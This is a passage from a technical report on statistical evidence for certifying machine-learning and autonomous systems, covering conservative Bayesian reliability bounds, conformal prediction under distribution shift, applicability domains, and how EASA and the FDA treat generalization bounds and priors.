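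Classical statistics works much better for less serious crashes because they happen more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 50 million miles and has 20 injury crashes but no deaths. The 95% confidence interval for injury crashes is 0.24 to 0.62 per million miles. If comparable human drivers have one per million miles, the analysis shows without a prior that the fleet clearly does better. For deaths, the same mileage gives an upper bound of six per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. To conclude that the fleet also causes fewer deaths, engineers would have to argue separately that whatever prevents injury crashes prevents fatal ones too.

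Takeovers by human safety drivers are even more frequent. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability models to 528 takeovers that the driverless-car company Waymo reported over 51 months. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next takeover was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but not to judge safety. Safety drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and can also miss danger. A long improving trend also doesn't show that the latest software update helped, and a harmful update would appear in the data only after new failures.

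### Carrying evidence over to updated software

If every update reset the count of test miles to zero, no developer could finish a long test. An assessor may instead state a probability $\phi$ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues derive the least favorable joint prior for the two versions. They start from a 90% belief that the old version met its goal, and from 69 million fatality-free miles driven by that version.

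| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice the 69 million miles that the old version needed. In the least favorable case, the 20% doubt is assigned to a combination in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than the human rate. The old version's clean record makes this combination more likely, so beyond some point, more miles on the old version increase the number needed on the new one. An assessor who could justify 90% belief that the new version meets its own safety goal would do better to start again, but believing that it is no worse than its predecessor doesn't justify that 90%.

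*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends this approach to more general arguments that a new situation is safer than an old one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends it to cars that change repeatedly and move between environments.

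### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations treat the tests as independent. But a car in sudden fog may make several mistakes in a row, and software whose internal state has become corrupted may keep failing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, add a second unknown, the probability $\lambda$ that one failure is followed by another. The chance of passing $n$ tests becomes

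$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda = x$, a failure does not change the probability of failing the next test, and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, a system that fails once keeps failing. The chance of passing all $n$ tests is then $1-x$ whatever the value of $n$, so a long record without failures is almost no evidence that $x$ is small.

Even a small doubt about independence can increase the number of tests needed or put 95% confidence out of reach. The assessor in the earlier example has 90% belief in the goal of 1 in 10,000. If the remaining 10% consists of 9% for an ordinary system at the limit of 1 in 1,000 and 1% for a system whose failures all come together, reaching 95% confidence takes about 1,010 tests instead of 830. If the split is 5% and 5%, confidence never exceeds 93%, however many tests the system passes.

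With the 1% doubt, confidence peaks at about 98% and then falls to 82% after 30,000 successes. A system exactly at the goal has only a 5% chance of passing that many tests, while the system with clustered failures has a 99.9% chance. A real assessor would probably conclude that the system was much better than its goal, but the least favorable prior assigns no probability to that. Stating some belief in a much lower failure probability would prevent the decline.

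Salako and Zhao (2022) describe the same behavior in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, using a nuclear protection system and driverless cars as examples. They warn that testing is futile if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, because favorable results eventually reduce that confidence. In some cases, a record with a few failures can justify more confidence than a perfect one, because an isolated failure followed by successes is evidence against clustering that a perfect record can't provide.

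### Where the prior belief can come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification and finding the share that proved free of safety faults after long operation. The assessor would lower this figure to allow for weaknesses in the data. Failure-free simulation could then raise it, provided the assessor didn't also count the same results among the $n$ tests.

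The zero-failure bound can be used to calculate the track record needed to justify a belief of 90%. To show at 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar systems meet the goal, an assessor needs 29 earlier systems, all of which met it. If the goal is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, each of those systems needs about 30,000 failure-free demands to show that it met the goal. For the driverless cars in the 2020 study, which were meant to be 100 times safer than human drivers, each earlier model would need 27 billion fatality-free miles. A track record can therefore justify $\theta$ for moderate goals but not for the most demanding ones.

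Expert confidence in a safety analysis is also open to doubt. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses used to authorize operation "are so often wrong". If a quarter of comparable analyses had proved wrong, an assessor could hardly start with more than 75% confidence in a new one. The example with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would then need 2,050 tests instead of 830.

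Part of the evidence for learned components has to come from the design around them, since engineers can't yet prove that a large network is correct. Zhao and colleagues base their 90% on simple safety systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable if the safety system catches the failures that the network produces. Popov is skeptical, citing evidence that the safety monitors in driverless cars are far from perfect. For the fuselage network, engineers could use a conventional strength calculation to catch dangerous overstatements, and $\theta$ would depend on how reliably it did so.

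Assessors who disagree about $\theta$ can state a range. If the range is 50% to 90%, the cautious choice is 50%, which requires 3,270 tests. But when the target is one failure in a billion hours, feasible testing can hardly change the initial belief. Suppose the goal is one failure in ten billion hours and the assessor is 90% confident that the system meets it. A million failure-free hours would raise confidence in the one-in-a-billion target from 90% to 90.01%.

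## When the validation data differ from operation

Statistical validation relies on a connection between the cases engineers have tested and the cases the system will meet. Conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. The bounds on failure rates require tests drawn at random from the demands of real operation, and the tests must be independent unless the analyst models their dependence. A Bayesian interval requires a likelihood that is correct for the new inputs, but those inputs need not resemble the tested ones.

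Engineers also have to decide what counts as one case. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats each complete simulation, with its own initial conditions, as one case. When the data come from a single experiment, it treats segments with different starting times as separate cases. Complete simulations are exchangeable if engineers draw the initial conditions at random. Cases from one experiment share equipment and history, so they are weak evidence about the next experiment.

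### The same intervals with a different mix

Suppose a network's intervals cover 97% of load cases in common conditions and 77% in rare ones, such as hard landings. If 10% of the calibration cases come from the rare conditions, overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. That figure holds only for this mix of conditions. If the aircraft moves to routes where half the load cases come from the previously rare conditions, coverage falls to 87%, and the intervals miss 13% of the time instead of 5%.

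Failure rates can change in the same way. A system might fail once in 10,000 demands in common conditions and once in 100 in rare ones. If 1% of demands occur in the rare conditions, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 5,000. If 10% do, the rate is about 1 in 920, which exceeds a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. The relation can also change, for example when a repair alters a panel's stiffness and the network has no input for repairs. The same inputs then correspond to a different reserve factor.

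### Calibration points from a designed sample

In engineering, the mix of cases in the validation data often doesn't match operation even at the start, because simulations take a lot of computing time and engineers therefore choose the runs deliberately. Lacasa and colleagues suggest building the dataset with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and places exactly one run in each slice.

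Such a design is good for training because it leaves few large gaps along any one input. A run picked at random from the design is also exchangeable with the others, so conformal coverage holds for such runs. But real flights are not picked at random from the design. With 26 inputs spread evenly and independently over their ranges, about 93.5% of the calibration cases would have at least one input outside the middle 90% of its range, whereas most real flights are gentle, with loads that rise and fall together.

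The resulting intervals may be too wide or too narrow for real flights, depending on where the errors are largest. The simplest remedy is to train on the designed sample and draw a separate calibration set at random from recorded or realistically simulated missions.

A designed test set also distorts the average error, which Pronzato and Rendas correct with the weights described earlier. For a surrogate that passes exactly through its training runs, they also try a cruder correction, counting those runs as additional cases with zero error. With 15 training runs and 15 test runs, this halves the estimated mean squared error. In 500 simulated examples, the corrected estimate was slightly too low but still more accurate than the plain average.

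A simulated population of aircraft raises the same problem. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) developed a monitor that warns test pilots before a maneuver becomes unsafe. Because the properties of an aircraft under test are uncertain, the team drew them at random from a known range and simulated a rudder maneuver. They repeated this until they had 50 unsafe runs, in which sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The monitor uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, then compares the prediction with stored safe and unsafe runs. Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor fails to warn in time in at most a chosen share of unsafe runs. The team built the monitor from ten different datasets and tested it on 500 trajectories, and the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

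The test trajectories came from the same simulator, so this result confirms the guarantee only for the simulated distribution of aircraft. If that distribution is wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply to the real aircraft. The guarantee is also an average over aircraft. In the team's setup, an aircraft's properties fully determine its path through the maneuver. A monitor with a 5% miss rate would therefore miss the danger every time on some unsafe aircraft and never on others, however often the pilot repeated the maneuver.

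### Weighting the calibration cases

If engineers know how the mix has changed, they can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, do this with the likelihood ratio $w(x)$, which is how common an input is in operation divided by how common it is in the calibration data. For a new input $x$, the procedure is:

1. Give each calibration score the weight $w(x_i)$.
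2. Add an infinite score, with weight $w(x)$, to stand for the new case.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to 1.
4. Sort the scores and take the smallest one at which the accumulated weight reaches 95%.

If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the weighting with two groups whose frequencies change, as in the example above. If 10 of 100 calibration cases are rare but half the cases in operation are, each common case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rare case gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

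The correction makes the calibration set effectively smaller. A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which here gives 36 instead of 100. For a new rare case, the infinite score has 4.8% of the total weight, so a finite 95% interval is only just possible. If the calibration set had contained eight rare cases instead of ten, that share would have been 5.2% and the interval would have been infinitely wide.

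Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from NASA airfoils, with five inputs and a 90% target. They created a shift by resampling the test cases to favor low frequencies and thick boundary layers. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, average coverage was:

| Method | Test data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | No shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary conformal | Shifted | 82.2% |
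| Weighted, true ratio | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated ratio | Shifted | 91.0% |

The team estimated the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from operational ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $p$ of being operational, the weight is $p/(1-p)$. This method requires a sample of operational inputs but not their true outputs, so it could work for an aircraft that records its loads in flight.

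The experiment was a favorable test because it had only five inputs and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the mathematical form of the artificial shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input being operational. This would have given an infinite weight, so the team limited the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Estimating the ratio for 26 correlated loads would be much harder. Weighting also can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, or for conditions that never appear in the calibration set.

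The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a guarantee for the calibration set in hand by running the weighted method at a stricter level. How much stricter depends on the bound used. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the calibration set as about 21 times smaller, although by the approximation above its effective size falls by less than a quarter.

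### When engineers don't know the shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit how much coverage an unknown shift can remove. Engineers fix weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 in advance, giving more weight to the cases they trust more, such as recent ones. Then

$$\text{loss of coverage} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes when calibration case $i$ and the new case trade places. The measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the cases are independent, $d_i$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case.

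The bound is useful when drift is slow. Suppose the distance from the present grows by 0.0001 with each step back in time. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases, the loss of coverage is at most about 10 percentage points. If each case has 99% of the weight of the next more recent one, the bound falls to about 2 points. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

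The bound is loose when the shift is large. When the mix goes from 90/10 to 50/50, the distance is 0.4, and with 100 equally weighted cases the bound guarantees only 32% coverage, although actual coverage is 87%. A tighter version compares only the distributions of the errors, and guarantees about 74% if the errors are normally distributed within each group. Engineers rarely know these distances, so they can use the bound to choose sensible weights but not to calculate a coverage figure for a certification file.

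Online adjustment avoids the need to know the distances. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Gibbs and Candès (2021) that keeps correcting the permitted miss rate $\alpha_t$ as results come in:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.05 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one interval in 20 misses, so the long-run miss rate approaches 5% however the data change.

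This requires the true output soon after each prediction. An electricity forecaster has it within hours, but engineers using the fuselage network would have to keep running the slow simulation to get it. The intervals also widen only after misses, which is too late if a miss can be dangerous. Although the network stays frozen, its intervals would keep changing after the authority had approved them.

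### Staying inside an applicability domain

Engineers can also refuse to use the model on unfamiliar inputs. Lacasa and colleagues describe three ways to define the applicability domain, the region where use is allowed. The loosest accepts an input if each of its values lies within the range seen in training, even if the combination is new. A stricter rule requires the input to lie inside the convex hull of the training data. This takes a lot of computation when there are many input variables, though engineers can reduce the number of variables first. The third rule uses a classifier trained to recognize inputs where the network's error will exceed a tolerance. The classifier is a second learned model that engineers have to validate, and it has few examples to learn from because large errors are rare.

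The calibration set must follow the same rule, because the coverage guarantee should describe only the cases that the system will accept. The mix of cases can also change within the approved domain. For example, hard landings can become five times as common while every input stays inside the domain.

Monitoring is therefore also necessary. In the example, engineers could raise an alarm whenever at least four load cases in a batch of 12 were rare. If the share of rare cases had risen from 10% to 50%, each batch would have a 93% chance of triggering the alarm, compared with 3% if the share had not changed. Detecting the resulting fall in coverage as reliably would take well over 100 cases with known true outputs. But engineers can monitor the mix of cases only if they know in advance which conditions matter.

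A check that Lacasa and colleagues designed for splitting the data could also be used to detect less obvious changes. It measures the distance from each test case to the nearest training case. At least 95% of these distances must fall within the middle 95% of the distances among training cases. The same calculation on loads recorded in service would show whether flights were moving away from the training data.

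### Whether Bayesian intervals widen enough

A correct Bayesian model does not need weights when the mix changes, because it gives a probability for each load case, regardless of how common such cases are. If the model had the right noise level for hard landings, its intervals would cover 95% of cases in both conditions and therefore in any mix. A model that assumed one noise level everywhere would have the same uneven coverage as before. Conformal calibration within each group also corrects the uneven coverage, if engineers have identified the groups.

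A Gaussian process widens its intervals for inputs far from the data, but how much depends on the chosen kernel. In models that combine a Gaussian process with a neural network, distance is measured between features the network has learned. Tangsali and colleagues point out that the network may give an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar one, in which case the intervals don't widen.

Their car study, described earlier, tested this directly. The team trained and calibrated its models on fastbacks, which have a sloping rear. It then tested them, with the same correction factors, on 100 notchbacks, which have a separate trunk, and 100 estatebacks, which have a long roof and a blunt rear. The last two columns show how much the pressure errors and the stated uncertainty grew from fastbacks to estatebacks.

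| Method | Coverage: fastback | Notchback | Estateback | Growth in error | Growth in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process model | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 24% | 4% |
| Dropout | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% | 18% | 3% |
| Ensemble of five | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 35% | 11% |

Uncertainty grew much less than error for every method. The ensemble kept its coverage even though its pressure errors grew the most. This is because coverage also includes surface friction, where the ensemble's errors grew less, and because it counts a large miss the same as a small one.

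None of the methods could identify the notchbacks as unfamiliar. Given one notchback and one fastback, they assigned the notchback more uncertainty 45% to 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For estatebacks, the figure was 88% for the ensemble, 72% for the Gaussian-process model and 65% for dropout.

Calibration worsened more when the test cases fell outside the physical range of the training data. The team trained models of airflow on 645 simulated airfoils at angles between −2.5° and 12.4°, calibrated them on 159 others in that range, and tested them on 196 cases up to 2.5° beyond either end. On these test cases, the typical error was 4.7 times the predicted standard deviation for the Gaussian-process model and 2.0 times for dropout. If the errors were normally distributed, nominal 95% intervals would cover only about a third of cases for the Gaussian-process model and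 two thirds for dropout. Dropout's smaller deterioration is not a clear advantage, because its predictions were already much less accurate within the training range.

The Gaussian process's posterior uncertainty was nevertheless higher for a case at an unfamiliar angle than for one at a familiar angle about 91% of the time. Engineers could use that uncertainty to decide which cases to send back to the full simulation, even though they couldn't trust the width of the intervals at unfamiliar angles.

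### Missing detail in failure records

Operational data can also mislead when the records are not detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyze a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous maneuver, but some records show only that it failed. The paper extends conservative Bayesian inference to records that distinguish the two failures and to records that don't.

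Omitting the type of failure from the record makes no difference if the monitor never fails, but it can matter a great deal after one failure. In the study's illustrative case, an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, and the monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. To restore 95% confidence, the assessor then needs about 10 billion more correct decisions if the record omits the type of failure, but about 10 trillion if the record includes it.

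The difference comes from the least favorable prior. When the type of failure is unknown, a good monitor can have either a very low total failure rate, which makes the observed failure unlikely, or a rate right at its goal, which makes the long clean record unlikely, but not both. When the type is known, the prior can make that type almost impossible for a good monitor while the other type keeps the total at the goal, so both observations count against the monitor being good. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors never fail in that way, no amount of further success restores the confidence.

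The factor of 1,000 depends on these extreme numbers. In the earlier example with a limit of 1 in 1,000, one failure raised the requirement to 7,660 tests. If the type of failure is recorded, and neither type can be rarer than one in two million, the requirement is about 9,270 tests. When the types are not recorded, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

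It can be hard to tell whether the monitor failed. If the car brakes and there is no collision, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking to judge whether it was necessary, and the study doesn't account for mistakes in that judgment. The study's bounds also apply only to one version of the software in one set of conditions, such as dry daytime city driving within a narrow range of speeds. After a software update or a change in driving conditions, the assessor needs one of the models that carry evidence from the old situation to the new one.

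## What certification rules ask for, and the case for and against Bayesian evidence

This evidence has to satisfy an authority, and aviation authorities are still writing their rules for machine learning. In Europe, Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) lists objectives for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and describes methods that EASA expects to accept for meeting those objectives. EASA calls the objectives usable but says they are not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

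### Generalization bounds

Under objective LM-04, an applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Under LM-14, the applicant then verifies those bounds on the test data.

A generalization bound limits how far a model's error in operation can differ from its error during development. Let $E_\text{in}$ be the average error on the training data and $E_\text{out}$ the expected error in operation. A bound has the form

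$$P\big(|E_\text{out}-E_\text{in}| < \varepsilon\big) > 1-\delta,$$

where the probability runs over all the training sets of the same size that engineers might have drawn. If $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point and $\delta$ is 5%, at least 95% of training sets would give a model whose error in operation is within one point of its training error. This is a frequentist claim, and it needs no prior. Because $E_\text{out}$ is an average over all inputs, a network can meet a tight bound and still do badly on hard landings.

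EASA gives the classical bound as an example. For $N$ training cases it is

$$|E_\text{out}-E_\text{in}| < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures the variety of functions the network could have learned. Suppose that $d$ is 10,000, that engineers have a million training cases, and that an error means an unacceptable overstatement of a reserve factor. At 95% confidence, the bound is 23 percentage points, so a network with no such errors in training could still make them in almost a quarter of operational cases. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion training cases. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

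The applicant can instead derive a bound from test data. The network's complexity doesn't affect this bound, because engineers freeze the network before testing it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error in operation exceeds the error on $n$ independent test cases by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with confidence $1-\delta$. About 15,000 test cases are enough for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence. The drawback, EASA notes, is that the applicant needs a large test set as well as a training set. The applicant would also need separate test cases to verify the bound under LM-14.

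A conformal predictor whose minimum coverage is guaranteed for the particular calibration set used would suit this objective, although EASA doesn't mention conformal prediction under LM-04. If an error means that an interval misses the true value, "at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence" bounds the error rate in operation at 10%, with the same confidence.

None of EASA's 15 learning objectives, LM-01 to LM-15, mentions priors or posteriors. The objectives neither require nor forbid Bayesian methods, but a credible interval alone would not meet LM-04, because its 95% probability is not a success rate over repeated datasets. A prior can still help produce a generalization bound. For a PAC-Bayes bound, engineers fix a prior over the network's weights before they see the training data. The bound is tighter if the distribution of weights after training stays close to that prior, and a bad prior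 makes it loose but still valid.

EASA normally prefers real-world test data, supplemented by synthetic data where appropriate, but for a surrogate model such as the fuselage network, it allows a test set made up entirely of results from a high-fidelity simulation. The applicant can then generate thousands of test cases, although these show only how well the network agrees with the simulation.

### The research behind the objectives

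Much of this approach comes from two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. The first produced the W-shaped process, which adds steps for data, training and verification of the trained model to the usual sequence of requirements and tests. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on the second project, explains how generalization guarantees feed into the safety assessment. According to the report, inputs in service must follow the distribution identified during development, and a monitor has to check that they do.

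They also warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee. Engineers who try 20 models and keep the best need a bound that holds for all 20 at once. With 15,000 test cases, a simple correction raises the bound from 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. An authority can insist on this correction only if the applicant discloses all 20 attempts.

EASA then commissioned MLEAP, a two-year project to find practical ways of meeting EASA's objectives, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to slides from EASA (2024), the project cost about €1.5 million, and one of its three tasks covered LM-04 and LM-14. *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, lists misunderstood generalization bounds among the common pitfalls. Some complexity measures based on the size of a network's weights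 correlate negatively with generalization, so the network that looks best on such a measure could do worse on new data than the alternatives.

The project also looked for ways to measure whether a dataset is complete and representative. Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties, and no method they tested could isolate any of them. They conclude that all the methods give "fuzzy" information and need rigorous expert analysis. The formula for a generalization bound contains no expert opinion, but applying it still requires someone to judge whether the data resemble what the model will receive in operation.

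### Rules and standards still in draft

In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which EASA wrote in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA has also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. In September 2026, EASA was still presenting Issue 03 to other aviation authorities as a proposal.

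Industry is writing its own standard through SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for aviation. Their joint document, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. When the draft opened for public comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of December 31 and supporting information due in June 2027. Until the standard is final, applicants can't rely on it to settle what statistical evidence an authority will accept.

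In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare EASA's approach with that of the FAA, which works project by project. One example is a Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and, like the fuselage network, replaces a slower calculation. In a document called an issue paper, the FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence for this network, including test results for accuracy and reliability. The network only gives advice, and its assurance level is D on a scale from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, to E.

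EASA can also agree on special conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will not initially accept machine-learning components that include items at level A or B, so applicants don't yet have to demonstrate the lowest failure rates for a network. Because EASA agrees on evidence project by project, an applicant can propose Bayesian methods, but has to persuade EASA to accept them without a published aviation standard for priors to cite.

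### How the US drug regulator treats priors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses priors directly in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a nonbinding draft from January 2026 that deals mainly with trials whose main conclusion comes from a Bayesian analysis. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* calls the draft the agency's clearest endorsement of modern Bayesian methods for this purpose. The draft relaxes the practice that Deliu and Liseo described.

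In a conventional trial, the usual limit on the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective, known as a Type I error, is 2.5%. In a Bayesian trial, the sponsor usually declares success if

$$P(d > a \mid \text{data}) > c,$$

where $d$ is the size of the treatment effect, $a$ is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and $c$ is the required probability.

The sponsor can choose $c$ so that the Type I error rate stays at 2.5%. The FDA considers this appropriate when the prior carries little information, or when the Bayesian calculations are used only to run a complicated design. If the prior accurately summarizes earlier evidence, the sponsor and the FDA can agree to interpret the posterior directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit means a 2% probability of no benefit. They can also base the criterion on the losses from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective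 one.

Whichever approach the sponsor takes, the FDA wants to see the trial's operating characteristics, which describe how often the design would lead to right and wrong conclusions. For a trial calibrated to Type I error, these are frequentist quantities such as the error rate, the chance of detecting a real benefit, and the coverage of the intervals. For other Bayesian trials, the sponsor averages over a prior and reports quantities such as the chance of success and the share of successful trials in which the drug works.

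The sponsor should repeat these calculations with several "design priors", including pessimistic ones. A design prior generates the true effects in the simulated trials, while the analysis prior, which is used to compute the final posterior, stays the same. This shows how often the analysis would lead to a wrong conclusion if its prior were mistaken.

### The same calculation for a fuselage panel

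Suppose an authority wants evidence that the network's average overstatement for the new panel type is below 2%. As in the earlier example, the engineers use a $N(0,1)$ prior and run one test with a standard error of 1. They claim success if the posterior probability of meeting the limit exceeds 95%, which requires a test result below 1.67.

The authority could instead require that a panel type exactly at the limit pass only 5% of the time. The test result would then have to be below 0.36, and the required posterior probability would rise from 95% to 99.5%.

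| Rule | Passes a type with no average overstatement | Passes a type exactly at the limit | Approved types above the limit, if the prior is right | Same, if types vary twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% posterior probability | 95% | 37% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Calibrated to 5% error | 64% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The calibrated rule is the ordinary frequentist test, so in this example the prior no longer affects any decision. An authority that accepts informative priors but also insists on the usual error rate gets a more complicated calculation and no benefit from the prior. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, also criticizes calibration to Type I error and cites an example from Frank Harrell in which mixing Bayesian and frequentist reasoning causes problems.

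An authority may still find the 37% hard to accept. That figure is the right concern if the new type might be unusual, but the 0.7% is more relevant if the new type is typical of a well-documented family. Even when types vary twice as much as the prior assumes, only 3% of the approved ones exceed the limit. Presenting all these figures, as the FDA recommends for trials, lets the authority judge the consequences of a wrong prior before the test.

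### The case for Bayesian evidence

Bayesian methods help most when new data are scarce and relevant older data exist. The FDA notes that sponsors have most often proposed informative priors for children's medicine and rare diseases, where large trials are difficult. The primary analysis in the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infections that the agency approved in 2022, incorporated results from an earlier trial. An aircraft manufacturer is in a similar position when a new panel type resembles older ones and each physical test is expensive.

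The gain can be large. In the example of 100 load cases, the prior based on similar panels contained as much information as another 100 load cases. Statisticians call this number the prior's effective sample size.

A prior also explicitly includes engineering knowledge in the calculation. For two diabetes drugs, FDA reviewers judged that the disease works similarly enough in children and adults to justify using adult results in supporting analyses of the children's trials. Engineers could make a similar argument from materials, geometry and buckling physics, or from the record of an earlier version of the network. A frequentist can present such knowledge elsewhere in the safety case, but then nobody has to state how much weight it gets.

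The two approaches also define the probability of a mistaken approval differently. As the FDA points out, a frequentist asks how often an ineffective drug would pass, while a Bayesian asks how likely it is that a drug that passed is ineffective. The second probability measures the risk an authority takes when it approves a particular product.

That probability can be combined with costs. If approving an unsafe product is $L$ times as costly as rejecting a safe one, approval has the lower expected loss when the probability of safety exceeds

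$$c=\frac{L}{L+1}.$$

A 95% threshold is right if a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold should be 99.9%. Engineers can't use a confidence level in this way.

### The applicant's interest in the prior

The applicant has a financial reason to choose a favorable prior. In the earlier example with a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, an applicant who claimed an initial belief of 90% would need only 830 failure-free tests. If the evidence justified only 50%, those tests would support 68% confidence rather than the 95% on the certificate. The least favorable prior doesn't prevent this, because it still takes the applicant's stated belief as given.

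The FDA's main answer is that sponsors should fix and justify the prior in the trial protocol. They should look for all relevant evidence, including evidence that supports skepticism, and explain any exclusions. In some cases, the agency sees an advantage in deciding how much to borrow from other trials before anyone knows those trials' results.

Fixing the prior in advance is harder for a learned model than for a clinical trial. A trial begins with a protocol, but engineers may have spent months looking at a network's errors before they write a validation plan. They could choose a prior that fits those errors, or count the same results in both the prior and the test. The authority could require the applicant to submit the prior before generating the final test cases, and to list the data used to choose it. A prior submitted early can still be too optimistic, so the authority also has to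 examine the evidence for it or set the prior itself.

The authority can also limit the prior's influence. The FDA suggests comparing the effective sample size of the prior with the size of the new trial. If the authority accepted only a quarter of the prior's weight in the example of 100 load cases, the prior would be worth 25 cases and the upper end of the interval would be 0.034 instead of 0.024. The FDA calls this discounting, and the size of the discount is a judgment, but the authority can see its effect directly.

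### Disagreement between assessors

Two competent assessors can start from different priors and reach different conclusions. Suppose one assessor believes that average overstatements vary between panel types with a standard deviation of 1, and another believes the standard deviation is 2. After a test result of 3, the first assessor's 95% interval is 0.11 to 2.89 and the second's is 0.65 to 4.15. If the limit is 3%, only the first assessor would conclude with 95% confidence that the panel type meets it.

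A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors and reports how the conclusion changes. Here it would show that one test can't settle the question. If ten tests also averaged 3, the intervals would be 2.14 to 3.32 and 2.31 to 3.54, and neither assessor would accept the panel type. When reasonable priors lead to different decisions, the authority can use the least favorable of them or ask for more data.

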